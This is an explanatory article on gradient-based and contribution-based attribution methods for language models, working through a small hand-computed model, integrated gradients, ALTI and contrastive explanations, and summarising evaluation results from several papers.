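# Gradient-based and contribution-based explanations of language models: what each says about the possible output words

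## What a language model outputs and what an explanation can be about

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots and translation systems use these probabilities to write one word at a time. The model calculates them using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why one word got a higher probability than another. Attribution methods try to explain this by giving each input word a score for how much it mattered. The scores for one input form an attribution map, which people often draw as a heat map over the text.

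Gradient-based methods measure how the score of one possible output word responds to small changes in the input. Contribution-based methods follow the input words forward through the network and estimate how much each contributes to the internal state from which the model computes all its scores. In 2022, the inventors of ALTI, a contribution-based method, wrote that gradient methods give a separate explanation for each possible output and ALTI does not. Whether they were right depends on the last few steps of the model's calculation.

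### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind that writes from left to right. The text is first split into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block combines the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions, using weights that the model computes for each input. Only this block moves information between positions. The feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately.

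Both blocks add their output to the vector they worked on. These additions are called residual connections, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, which rescales it and keeps training stable.

To predict the next token the model needs only one vector from the top of the stack, the one at the last position. This is the final hidden state, *h*. The model multiplies it by the output matrix (many papers call it the unembedding matrix), which holds one vector *u* for every item in the vocabulary. The dot product of *h* with a word's output vector is that word's logit, its raw score:

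logit(w) = u_w · h

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ_v exp(logit(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If every logit rises by the same amount, no probability changes. So, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, logits have no absolute scale, and a logit of 5.5 means little until one knows the others. Dot products also distribute over sums: anyone who can write *h* as a sum of pieces can write every logit as a sum of pieces too. *DePass* (2025), a recent attribution method, uses exactly this step to divide a word's logit among the input tokens.

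A classifier is a program that picks one label from a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". Next-token prediction has the same form, with the vocabulary as the set of classes. Each token has its own output vector, logit and probability. The softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. The explanation literature therefore uses the term "output class" even when the output is a word.

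The number of classes matters in practice. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, note that a language model often selects from tens of thousands of tokens, and that each selection determines part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient maps usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That explains the "-ing", but not why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", which is equally grammatical.

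### A model small enough to compute by hand

Take the context "dogs often" and a model with three possible next words. All its vectors have two entries.

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| Embedding of "dogs" | (4, 8) |
| Embedding of "often" | (8, 0) |
| Output vector of "bark" | (0.5, 1) |
| Output vector of "barks" | (0.5, −1) |
| Output vector of "blue" | (−0.5, 0) |

The model has a single attention step with fixed weights, 0.25 for "dogs" and 0.75 for "often". The final hidden state is therefore

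h = 0.25 × (4, 8) + 0.75 × (8, 0) = (1, 2) + (6, 0) = (7, 2).

For "bark" the logit is 0.5 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 5.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for "barks" and −3.5 for "blue", and the softmax converts the three logits into probabilities of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0001. One can read the first entry of *h* as "a verb comes next" and the second as "the subject is plural". A large first entry gives both verbs higher logits than "blue", while only the second entry affects the difference between the logits of "bark" and "barks".

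The model omits residual connections, normalisation, feed-forward blocks, and any dependence of the attention weights on the input. Its logits are therefore weighted sums of the embeddings, and each token's contribution to *h* is unambiguous. In a real transformer, the omitted parts make these contributions open to dispute and cause much of the disagreement between methods.

### Four quantities to explain

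An attribution map always explains some quantity, even when the paper presenting the map does not name it. The small model has four quantities that a map could explain.

| Explained quantity | Value in the small model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One word's logit | 5.5 for "bark" | Why did "bark" score high? |
| Gap between two logits | 5.5 − 1.5 = 4 | Why "bark" rather than "barks"? |
| Whole distribution | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0001 | Why this spread of probabilities? |
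| Final hidden state | (7, 2) | Which tokens went into the state behind all the scores? |

Gradient methods usually explain a single logit. Some researchers explain the word's probability instead, which also depends on all the other logits through the softmax. Because logits have no absolute scale, a map of one logit would give a high score to an input token that raised all logits equally, even though that token changed no probability.

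Subtracting one word's logit from another's removes whatever the two logits share. Exponentiating the difference gives the ratio of the two words' probabilities. In the small model, the logit for "bark" is 4 higher than the logit for "barks", so "bark" is exp(4), or about 55, times as probable. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains differences of this kind between the singular and plural forms of a verb.

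Sometimes no single output word is the right one to explain. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) had a LLaMA model translate lines of Dante. Where the Italian allowed many English phrasings, the model spread its probability over several words, so picking one of them to explain would have been arbitrary. They explain changes in the whole distribution instead. A further variant explains the model's confidence, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks.

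Unlike the other three, the final hidden state doesn't refer to any word. It determines all the logits only in combination with the output matrix. If the output vectors of "bark" and "barks" were swapped, the small model would predict "dogs often barks", but *h* would still be (7, 2), with "dogs" contributing (1, 2) and "often" contributing (6, 0).

### Sensitivity and contribution

Explanation methods also differ in whether they measure sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity, which a gradient measures, is how much a quantity would change if an input changed slightly. A contribution is the share of the actual total that came from an input. For example, if a shopper buys eight kilos of potatoes at £1 a kilo and 100 grams of cheese at £20 a kilo, the bill is £10. Potatoes contributed £8 of that, but the bill is far more sensitive to cheese, because one more kilo would add £20, compared with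 £1 for potatoes.

On a bill with no discounts, each item's contribution is its price times the amount bought. If the shop takes £1 off for buying both items, the total falls to £9, but arithmetic alone can't determine which item's share should shrink. Tokens in a transformer interact like this all the time, so any method that reports contributions has to rely on an assumed rule for dividing the joint effects.

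Researchers studying image classifiers drew this distinction early. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) observed that derivatives show what change would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than what in the picture is evidence of a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers because changing those pixels could uncover more of the rooster, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

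Researchers use these terms differently. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes "sensitivity" from "saliency", which it defines as each word's effect on the actual prediction. Saliency in this sense is close to contribution. The paper counts the plain gradient as sensitivity and the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding as saliency. Arras and colleagues use "relevance", "contribution" and "attribution" interchangeably.

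### The claim of 2022

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) estimates how much each token's vector contributes to the vectors of the next layer, then combines these estimates across layers up to the final hidden state. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced it for text classifiers in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. Under "Limitations", they write that the method "does not consider the classifier on top of the Transformer", so it gives no separate explanation for each output class, "as opposed to gradient-based methods".

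The same group extended the method to translation models as ALTI+ in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022). The paper repeats the caveat almost word for word, with "softmax layer" in place of "classifier" and the target vocabulary as the set of classes. "Softmax layer" must include the output matrix here, because the softmax function itself contains nothing specific to any word.

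Both passages base their claims on how the methods work and report no experiment. The reasoning is sound for ALTI, because a calculation that never uses the output vectors cannot depend on which output vector is of interest. Such a method is class-blind, meaning that it gives the same map for every class, whereas a class-specific method requires a class to be chosen first. Arras and colleagues restated this part of the claim in 2025, describing ALTI and its forerunner, attention rollout, as "typically not directly related to a specific class/token prediction".

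ALTI+ produces one row of scores for each step of a translation, and every candidate word for that step would get the same row. This is easy to miss because each word of the translation has its own row. ALTI uses no gradients, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a gradient-based method that attributes each generated word to source words.

The other half, about gradient methods, needs more care, because the 2022 contrast combines two independent differences. First, ALTI measures contributions, while a gradient measures sensitivities. Second, ALTI stops at the hidden state, while the usual gradient map starts from a logit. One can also compute contributions to a logit, or take the gradient of the hidden state, as Liu and colleagues do in their derivation. That gradient isn't specific to any word until it is multiplied by an output vector. Arras and colleagues add that even a gradient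 that starts from a logit explains the logit's derivatives and not its actual value, so a gradient map can be specific to "bark" without accounting for the 5.5.

### How researchers test a map

Deletion tests remove the tokens that a map ranks highest and measure how the probability of the predicted class changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, defines two scores. Comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the probability without the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the original probability minus the probability with only the top tokens, so lower is better. In the small model, setting the embedding of "dogs" to zero reduces the probability of "bark" from 0.98 to 0.50, while zeroing "often" reduces it only to 0.94. A map that ranks "dogs" first therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0.05. To avoid choosing a single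 cut-off, *ERASER* averages each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. It calls the result the area over the perturbation curve, a measure that Samek and colleagues had devised for images by scrambling patches of pixels in ranked order. Bastings and Filippova warn that text with tokens removed is unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. These tests also follow only the predicted class, so a map that doesn't distinguish between classes can do well on them.

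Known-evidence tests use cases where grammar or the design of the task determines which token must decide the answer. In "dogs often bark", that token is "dogs", because the verb has to agree with its subject. Yin and Neubig sort the tokens by score, find the rank of the first one that belongs to the evidence, and take one divided by that rank, so first place gives 1 and second place gives 1/2. The average over many sentences is the mean reciprocal rank. This average has to be compared with a baseline, since random scores are likely to rank the evidence high when inputs are short. In the tests of Arras and colleagues, random scores reached 0.36 on GPT-2 and 0.15 on BERT, whose inputs were longer. The test also needs correct labels. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence,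 even where the verb belonged to another subject. When the labels were corrected, the score of the paper's method on the small version of GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Finally, the test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, but a model may get the verb right in some other way.

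## Gradient saliency: how one word's score responds to each input token

Training a neural network requires derivatives, so every deep learning library can compute them, and gradient saliency uses the same procedure. The user runs the model on a text and picks one number from its output, such as the logit of "bark". One backward pass, from that number to the input, gives its derivative with respect to every entry of every token's embedding. The chosen number determines which output word is explained, so explaining "barks" instead requires another backward pass from the logit of "barks".

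*ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, takes derivatives of the log-probability the model gives each answer option in a multiple-choice question. A question with four options therefore gets four maps over the same question tokens.

An embedding in a real model has hundreds or thousands of entries, and its gradient has just as many. Gradient methods differ mainly in how they turn the gradient into one score per token.

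### Gradient norm and gradient × input

The simplest way is to take the length of the gradient vector:

gradient norm of token i for word w = ‖ ∂logit(w) / ∂x_i ‖

where x_i is the embedding of token i. In the small model, "dogs" has an attention weight of 0.25, so the gradient of the "bark" logit with respect to "dogs" is 0.25 × (0.5, 1) = (0.125, 0.25), which has length 0.28. The weight of "often" is 0.75, and its gradient has length 0.84.

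Liu and colleagues prove for the general case that this length is the most the logit can change, per unit of distance, when the embedding moves very slightly in any direction. Moving "dogs" by 0.1 can therefore change the logit of "bark" by at most 0.028. However, the moved vector is usually not the embedding of any word, and replacing "dogs" with "dog" or deleting it is a much larger jump, whose effect the gradient may not predict. The norm is also never negative, so it doesn't separate evidence for a word from evidence against it. The norms don't add up to the logit either, since 0.28 and 0.84 make 1.12 and the logit is 5.5.

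Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding:

gradient × input of token i for word w = (∂logit(w) / ∂x_i) · x_i

For "bark" this gives "dogs" 0.125 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.5 and "often" 3. These add up to the logit of 5.5 only because the small model is linear. Ferrando and colleagues present gradient saliency as a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the model with a linear function that matches it near the actual input. Multiplying by the whole embedding extends that linear function to the zero vector. A real transformer isn't linear over that range, so the scores generally don't add up to its logit.

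### Integrated gradients

The linear approximation works poorly where a function has flattened out, a problem known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient methods give x a score of zero, even though x is the only input.

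The small model has the same problem if one explains a probability. The probability of "bark" is already 0.98, so it can't rise much further. Gradient × input for this probability assigns 0.071 to "dogs" and 0.0007 to "often", a total of about 0.07.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by averaging gradients along a path. The path is a straight line from a baseline b, an input meant to represent the absence of information, to the actual input x:

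IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the output number the user has picked, so the class enters the calculation as before. The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(b), although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

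With the zero vector as the baseline input, the small model gives each of its three words a probability of 1/3. Integrated gradients attributes 0.48 of the rise from 0.33 to 0.98 to "dogs" and 0.17 to "often". The logit's gradient is constant along the path, so integrated gradients gives the same values for the logit as gradient × input, 2.5 and 3.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because that input is smaller all along the straight path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's effect over the possible orders in which the inputs could be changed, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice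 between these results "somewhat subjective".

### How the baseline, the norm and the target change the map

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline for text. No real text has zero embeddings, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words small ones. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that an untrained padding vector, which may be all zeros, could lie close to a meaningful word. It recommends the mask token of models such as BERT, which are trained to fill in masked words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the model's output for mask and padding baselines. The output should be close to zero when the input carries no information. For inputs of 100 tokens, it was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding.

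Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the tokens in an integrated gradients map. With the zero vector as the baseline in the small model, both words supported "bark", and "often" had the higher score. If the baseline is instead the average of the two embeddings, (6, 4), the logit of "bark" is 7 at the baseline and 5.5 at the actual input. The scores must then sum to −1.5, and "dogs" gets +0.75 while "often" gets −2.25. Both maps are correct, since they compare the input with different baselines.

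Most chatbots run on models that write from left to right, and these models usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. The paper explains a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask can serve as the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models, and they blame the points near the baseline, which are unlike anything in the training data. But *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

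The choice of norm can also change which token ranks higher. The L2 norm is ordinary length, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. If one token has the gradient (3, 0) and another has (2, 2), the first scores higher under L2 (3 versus 2.83), but the second scores higher under L1 (4 versus 3). Some researchers average the entries instead, which lets positive and negative ones cancel.

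*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the results can differ. For one prediction of a BERT sentiment classifier, the L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names would have learned little from these scores. To find out which settings to trust, Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data with planted tokens that determined the label, then checked whether each method ranked those tokens first. The norm, the baseline and the choice between logit and probability could all significantly affect the results. On BERT, the plain L2 norm did very well, although other researchers had dismissed it as too simple.

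In the small model, switching from logit to probability reverses the gradient × input ranking. For the logit of "bark", "often" scores 3 and "dogs" scores 2.5. For the probability of "bark", "dogs" scores about 100 times higher than "often", because "often" raises the logits of "bark" and "barks" equally and so barely affects their relative probability.

### One definition, three identical rankings

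All of these methods are class-specific, but they may still give the same map for different words. Here are the scores for all three possible next words in the small model.

| Word explained | Gradient norm, "dogs" | Gradient norm, "often" | Gradient × input, "dogs" | Gradient × input, "often" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bark" | 0.28 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 3 |
| "barks" | 0.28 | 0.84 | −1.5 | 3 |
| "blue" | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −3 |

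The gradient norms for "bark" and "barks" are identical. Those for "blue" are smaller but in the same 1 to 3 ratio, so a heat map that rescales the scores to a fixed range would look the same for all three words. The gradient norm is class-specific by definition, but here it isn't class-discriminating, meaning it doesn't give different classes different explanations. Gradient × input does better, because it gives "dogs" a positive score for "bark" and a negative score for "barks", as it should for a plural subject.

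The ratio is exact because each embedding is multiplied by a single number (in matrix terms, a scalar multiple of the identity) in its contribution to *h*. The gradient is that number times the output word's vector, so changing the output word changes both tokens' gradient norms by the same factor.

In a real transformer, a full matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) links each token to *h*, and it can pass on some directions and block others. Suppose that "dogs" affected only the second entry of *h*, the one for number, and "often" affected only the first, with a weight of 1 in each case. The gradient norms for "bark" would be 1 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "often", while those for "blue" would be 0 and 0.5, so the ranking of the tokens now depends on the output word. "Bark" and "barks" would still get identical norms, because their output vectors differ only in a sign and the norm discards signs.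 In real models, the maps for different words can therefore differ to varying degrees, and one has to measure how much.

### Do the maps differ in real models?

Gradient maps for different output words sometimes clearly differ. Liu and colleagues gave a small LLaMA-3.2 model a description of a person and computed gradient norms for two possible continuations. The map for "liberal" highlighted "Columbia", and the map for "conservative" highlighted "the South". But this is only one example, chosen as an illustration.

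An earlier and larger experiment pointed to the opposite conclusion. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tested explanations of how RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classified film reviews as positive or negative and news stories as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each class, they added up each token's scores over all the texts that the model had assigned to that class, then weighted the totals to favour words that are rare in Wikipedia. Finally, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens for one class were also in the top 50 for another, reasoning that a strong sign of a positive review should not also be a strong sign of a negative one.

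For film reviews, the gradient norm gave 3 shared tokens out of 50, one of them "pokemon", and integrated gradients gave 5, including "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious". News stories overlapped much more. With integrated gradients, they had from 8 shared tokens for Sports and Sci/Tech to about 24 for World and Sports. Many were weekdays, news agencies and fragments of city names from the first line of a story. Hou and Castanon's own method takes the gradient at a middle layer of the network and translates the result back into input tokens. It gave no shared tokens for reviews and at most 6 for any pair of news topics. Hou and Castanon concluded that the lower layers add information about language structure that has little to do with the class.

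The experiment is weaker evidence about class-specificity than it seems, because it never explains the same text for two classes. Sports stories and business stories contain different words, so even a method that ignores the class could score well by highlighting the distinctive words in each story. High overlap could also be correct if the classifier does use datelines. Low overlap also did not go with success at finding the tokens the model depends on. On the news data, an estimate of Shapley values shared 20 top tokens between World and Sports, yet it ranked first when Hou and Castanon hid tokens and measured the loss of accuracy.

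A more direct test keeps the input fixed and changes only the class. Researchers have mostly run it on image classifiers. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made two maps of each picture, one for the model's most probable class and one for the runner-up. They compared the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested statistically whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses class gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps, passed this test on only one of four networks, and it failed on that network as well when Williamson and colleagues read the features from a different layer. On two of the other networks the p-value was 1, so the typical overlap was well above half.

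Some overlap between the maps is reasonable when the top two classes are both dog breeds. It is harder to justify in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), which used a picture of a dog and a cat. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals, produced very similar maps for the two animals. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the picture separated the animals better, but the map for "cat" still highlighted the dog.

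These percentages don't apply to language models, but one cause of the overlap does. The gradient of a word's logit is the word's output vector multiplied by the Jacobian, so two words with nearly the same output vector get nearly the same gradients in any model. The saliency maps are therefore hardest to tell apart when the candidate words are closely related, which is often when a user most wants to know why the model preferred one. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits removes the shared part.

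Position may be another cause. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) measured gradient norms for the predicted token in models with 7 to 176 billion parameters. The norms tended to be high at the start and end of the context and low in the middle. For one of the models, the paper reproduced most of this U shape from the architecture alone. That part of the map would presumably be the same for every candidate word, but the paper took gradients only for the predicted word.

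### Noise, random weights and manipulation

Gradients can also change erratically between almost identical inputs, which makes the maps noisy. SmoothGrad, the method from the dog and cat example, adds small random changes to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The averaged map is steadier but not necessarily more specific to a class. In Hou and Castanon's film reviews, SmoothGrad had 6 shared tokens, while the plain gradient had 3. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, add that the noise accumulates when a model writes a long text, because every new token needs its own map.

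A more basic criticism came from research on images, where some gradient-based maps hardly changed after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't explain what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the check on text and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps more for text than for images. This answers part of the criticism, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong tokens.

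Gradients can also be manipulated deliberately. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) merges a model with a second network whose gradients dominate the original ones, while the predictions stay almost the same. The resulting maps are correct derivatives of the merged model, but they mislead anyone who uses them to identify the words behind a prediction. Because the attack requires changing the model's weights, it matters less to developers studying their own model than to an auditor who receives a model from someone else. The auditor can test the map by deleting the highlighted words and running the model again. Since the attack barely changes the predictions, this test should show that those words hardly mattered.

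## Why this word and not that one: contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is an attribution map meant to explain why a model predicted one word, the target, rather than a named alternative, the foil. For "dogs often bark", it could explain why the model predicted "bark" rather than "barks". The usual way to make one is to subtract the foil's logit from the target's and attribute the difference to the input tokens.

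### Why a single logit is not enough

The softmax ignores any shift that is the same for every logit, so a model's predictions determine only the differences between its logits. Such a shift can still change the map of each single logit, so two models can make identical predictions and have different maps for "bark".

In the small model, for example, adding (1, 0) to all three output vectors raises every logit by 7, the first entry of *h*, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient × input score of "dogs" for "bark" rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and that of "often" rises from 3 to 9. Adding (−1, 0) instead gives 1.5 and −3, so "often" seems to count against "bark". For "bark" minus "barks", "dogs" scores 4 and "often" scores 0 in all three versions, because the added vector cancels out.

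The added amount can also depend on the input. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, which can have any pattern, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that a single logit's gradient means nothing on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives a working example with an image classifier, making all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last feature map. This radically changes the Grad-CAM heat map, but not heat maps computed from the probabilities.

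A two-class classifier can output either one score, where positive means "yes", or two logits that go through a softmax. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), prove that for a linear model, training makes the weights of the single score equivalent to the difference between the weights of the two logits. A map of only one logit therefore leaves out part of what decides the answer.

### The objection that the weights fix the logits

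One can object that a trained model has only one set of output vectors, the set without (1, 0) added, so a logit of 5.5 for "bark" is as much a fact about the model as a probability of 0.98. Logit gradients also often highlight sensible parts of the input, which would be strange if they were arbitrary.

The training loss doesn't favour any particular shift in the logits, even though the weights fix their values. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that the softmax cancels shifts, so training doesn't push a classifier to relate them to anything in the image. Many training runs include a penalty on large weights, which would favour some shifts over others, but not because they improve any prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that two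 training runs could produce models with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit maps. The paper shows algebraically that this is possible but doesn't train such a pair, so how often it happens is unclear.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit gradients look sensible in practice because classifiers also learn something about what typical images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this. They trained one image classifier with a penalty that encouraged such learning and another with a penalty that discouraged it. The first classifier's gradients were better at identifying pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy, even though the classifier itself was less accurate (72.2% against 74.9%). Good logit gradients therefore don't necessarily come from a classifier's ability to tell classes apart.

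So the objection holds if we want to know how a model computes a particular logit, but not if we want to know why it wrote "bark", because the part of the logit that every word shares had no effect on that choice.

### Log-probabilities already contain a contrast

The logarithm of a word's probability is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits:

log p(w) = logit(w) − log Σ_v exp(logit(v))

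Differentiating the last term gives the gradient of every logit, each multiplied by exp(logit(v)) / Σ exp(logit), which is just that word's probability. Therefore

∇ log p(w) = ∇ logit(w) − Σ_v p(v) ∇ logit(v)

The gradient of a word's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. Explaining a log-probability therefore already compares the word with an average alternative, and any shift shared by all the logits cancels out.

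In the small model, the gradient × input scores of "dogs" are 2.5 for "bark", −1.5 for "barks" and −0.5 for "blue". Their average, weighted by the words' probabilities, is 2.428. Subtracting this from 2.5 gives "dogs" a score of 0.072 for the log-probability of "bark". The same calculation gives "often" 0.0007. "Dogs" ranks first, as it does for "bark" minus "barks", but the scores are tiny because "bark" itself has a weight of 0.98 in the average, so the subtraction mostly cancels its score.

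As the model becomes certain, these scores approach zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then easily dominate the gradient. They also show that a tiny but rapid ripple in the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct class) can change its gradient enormously while barely changing its value. Using log-probabilities solves the problem of shifts, but gradients remain unreliable in general.

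Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, except for methods affected by vanishing gradients. They suggest log-probabilities as a third option, though in their first tests the maps rarely looked different from those for probabilities. This is expected for a gradient at a single input, because the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, so the two maps are the same after rescaling. Methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, can give different maps because the probability changes along the path.

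The difference between two logits doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, and it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. But the user has to choose the word to compare against.

### Why people ask about alternatives

Another argument for contrast, independent of the softmax, comes from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). It draws on research in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". Suppose someone asks why a company hired a certain person. Applying for the job was one cause, but it doesn't explain why the company chose that person over another applicant. A relevant degree doesn't explain the choice either if both applicants had one.

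In the output layer of a classifier or language model, the difference between two logits is the dot product of *h* with a single vector, the target's output vector minus the foil's. Jacovi and colleagues point out that any part of *h* at right angles to this vector contributes equally to both logits, so an explanation of the contrast can discard it. For "bark" and "barks" the vector is (0, 2), which leaves only the second entry of *h*, the one for grammatical number.

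An explanation can also start from a feature of the input and identify which alternative it helped rule out. Jacovi and colleagues did this with a RoBERTa model that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model tended to answer "follows" when all the content words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. They removed the information about this overlap from the model's internal representation, then compared "follows" with each alternative separately. The share of "follows" in the two answers' combined probability fell by 0.43 against "neither", but only by 0.006 against "contradicts". The overlap had therefore helped rule out "neither" but had hardly helped rule out "contradicts".

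### Three contrastive methods for language models

Yin and Neubig brought contrastive explanations to language models in 2022 by adapting three existing methods. With t for the target and f for the foil, let gap = logit(t) − logit(f). The scores for token i are then:

contrastive gradient norm = ‖ ∂gap / ∂x_i ‖

contrastive gradient × input = (∂gap / ∂x_i) · x_i

contrastive erasure = gap − (gap with x_i set to zero)

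Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm for their contrastive gradient-norm method. Their erasure method needs no gradients, but it needs an additional run of the model for every input token. Ferrando and colleagues later applied the same subtraction, the predicted word's logit minus the alternative's, to ALTI-Logit, which splits a logit among the input tokens.

For "bark" against the foil "barks" in the small model, contrastive gradient × input and contrastive erasure both give "dogs" 4 and "often" 0. The contrastive gradient norm gives "dogs" 0.5 and "often" 1.5, so it ranks the wrong word first. "Often" contributes nothing to the gap between the scores of "bark" and "barks", but changing its embedding would strongly affect that gap because the model attends more to "often" than to "dogs". Adding a foil changes the quantity being explained, but a norm still measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

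In the example "Can you stop the dog from barking", contrastive maps depended on the foil in an intuitive way. The word "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

### Grammar tests

To test the methods beyond individual examples, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. One pair contrasts "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with "Many teenagers were helping herself", where "teenagers" is the evidence for the correct pronoun. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find such evidence in sentences that test five kinds of grammar, then measured how highly each method ranked it for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo, a similar model (2.7 billion). The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the evidence, averaged over the 11 sets of sentences for which they report results.

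| Method | GPT-2, one logit | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, one logit | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Contrast improved all three methods on both models, but mostly only slightly. On GPT-Neo, erasure improved most clearly, while contrastive gradient × input did no better than random scores and did worse than the ordinary version on 8 of the 11 sets.

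Contrast generally helped more when the evidence was further from the predicted word, which these averages don't show. For pronouns like "themselves", where the evidence was about three tokens back, contrast raised the score of gradient × input on GPT-2 from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. But when the evidence was the token right before the prediction, as in "this mouse", ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version only 0.51. Ordinary maps tend to favour the previous token, so they do very well when that token is the evidence.

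The ordinary score loses this advantage in sentences such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys", where one adjective separates "those" from the noun. It drops to 0.35, below the contrastive score of 0.48.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students saw the text, usually with a saliency map, and made 4,000 guesses in total. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases, so a student who always chose the correct word would have guessed its prediction only half the time.

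| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
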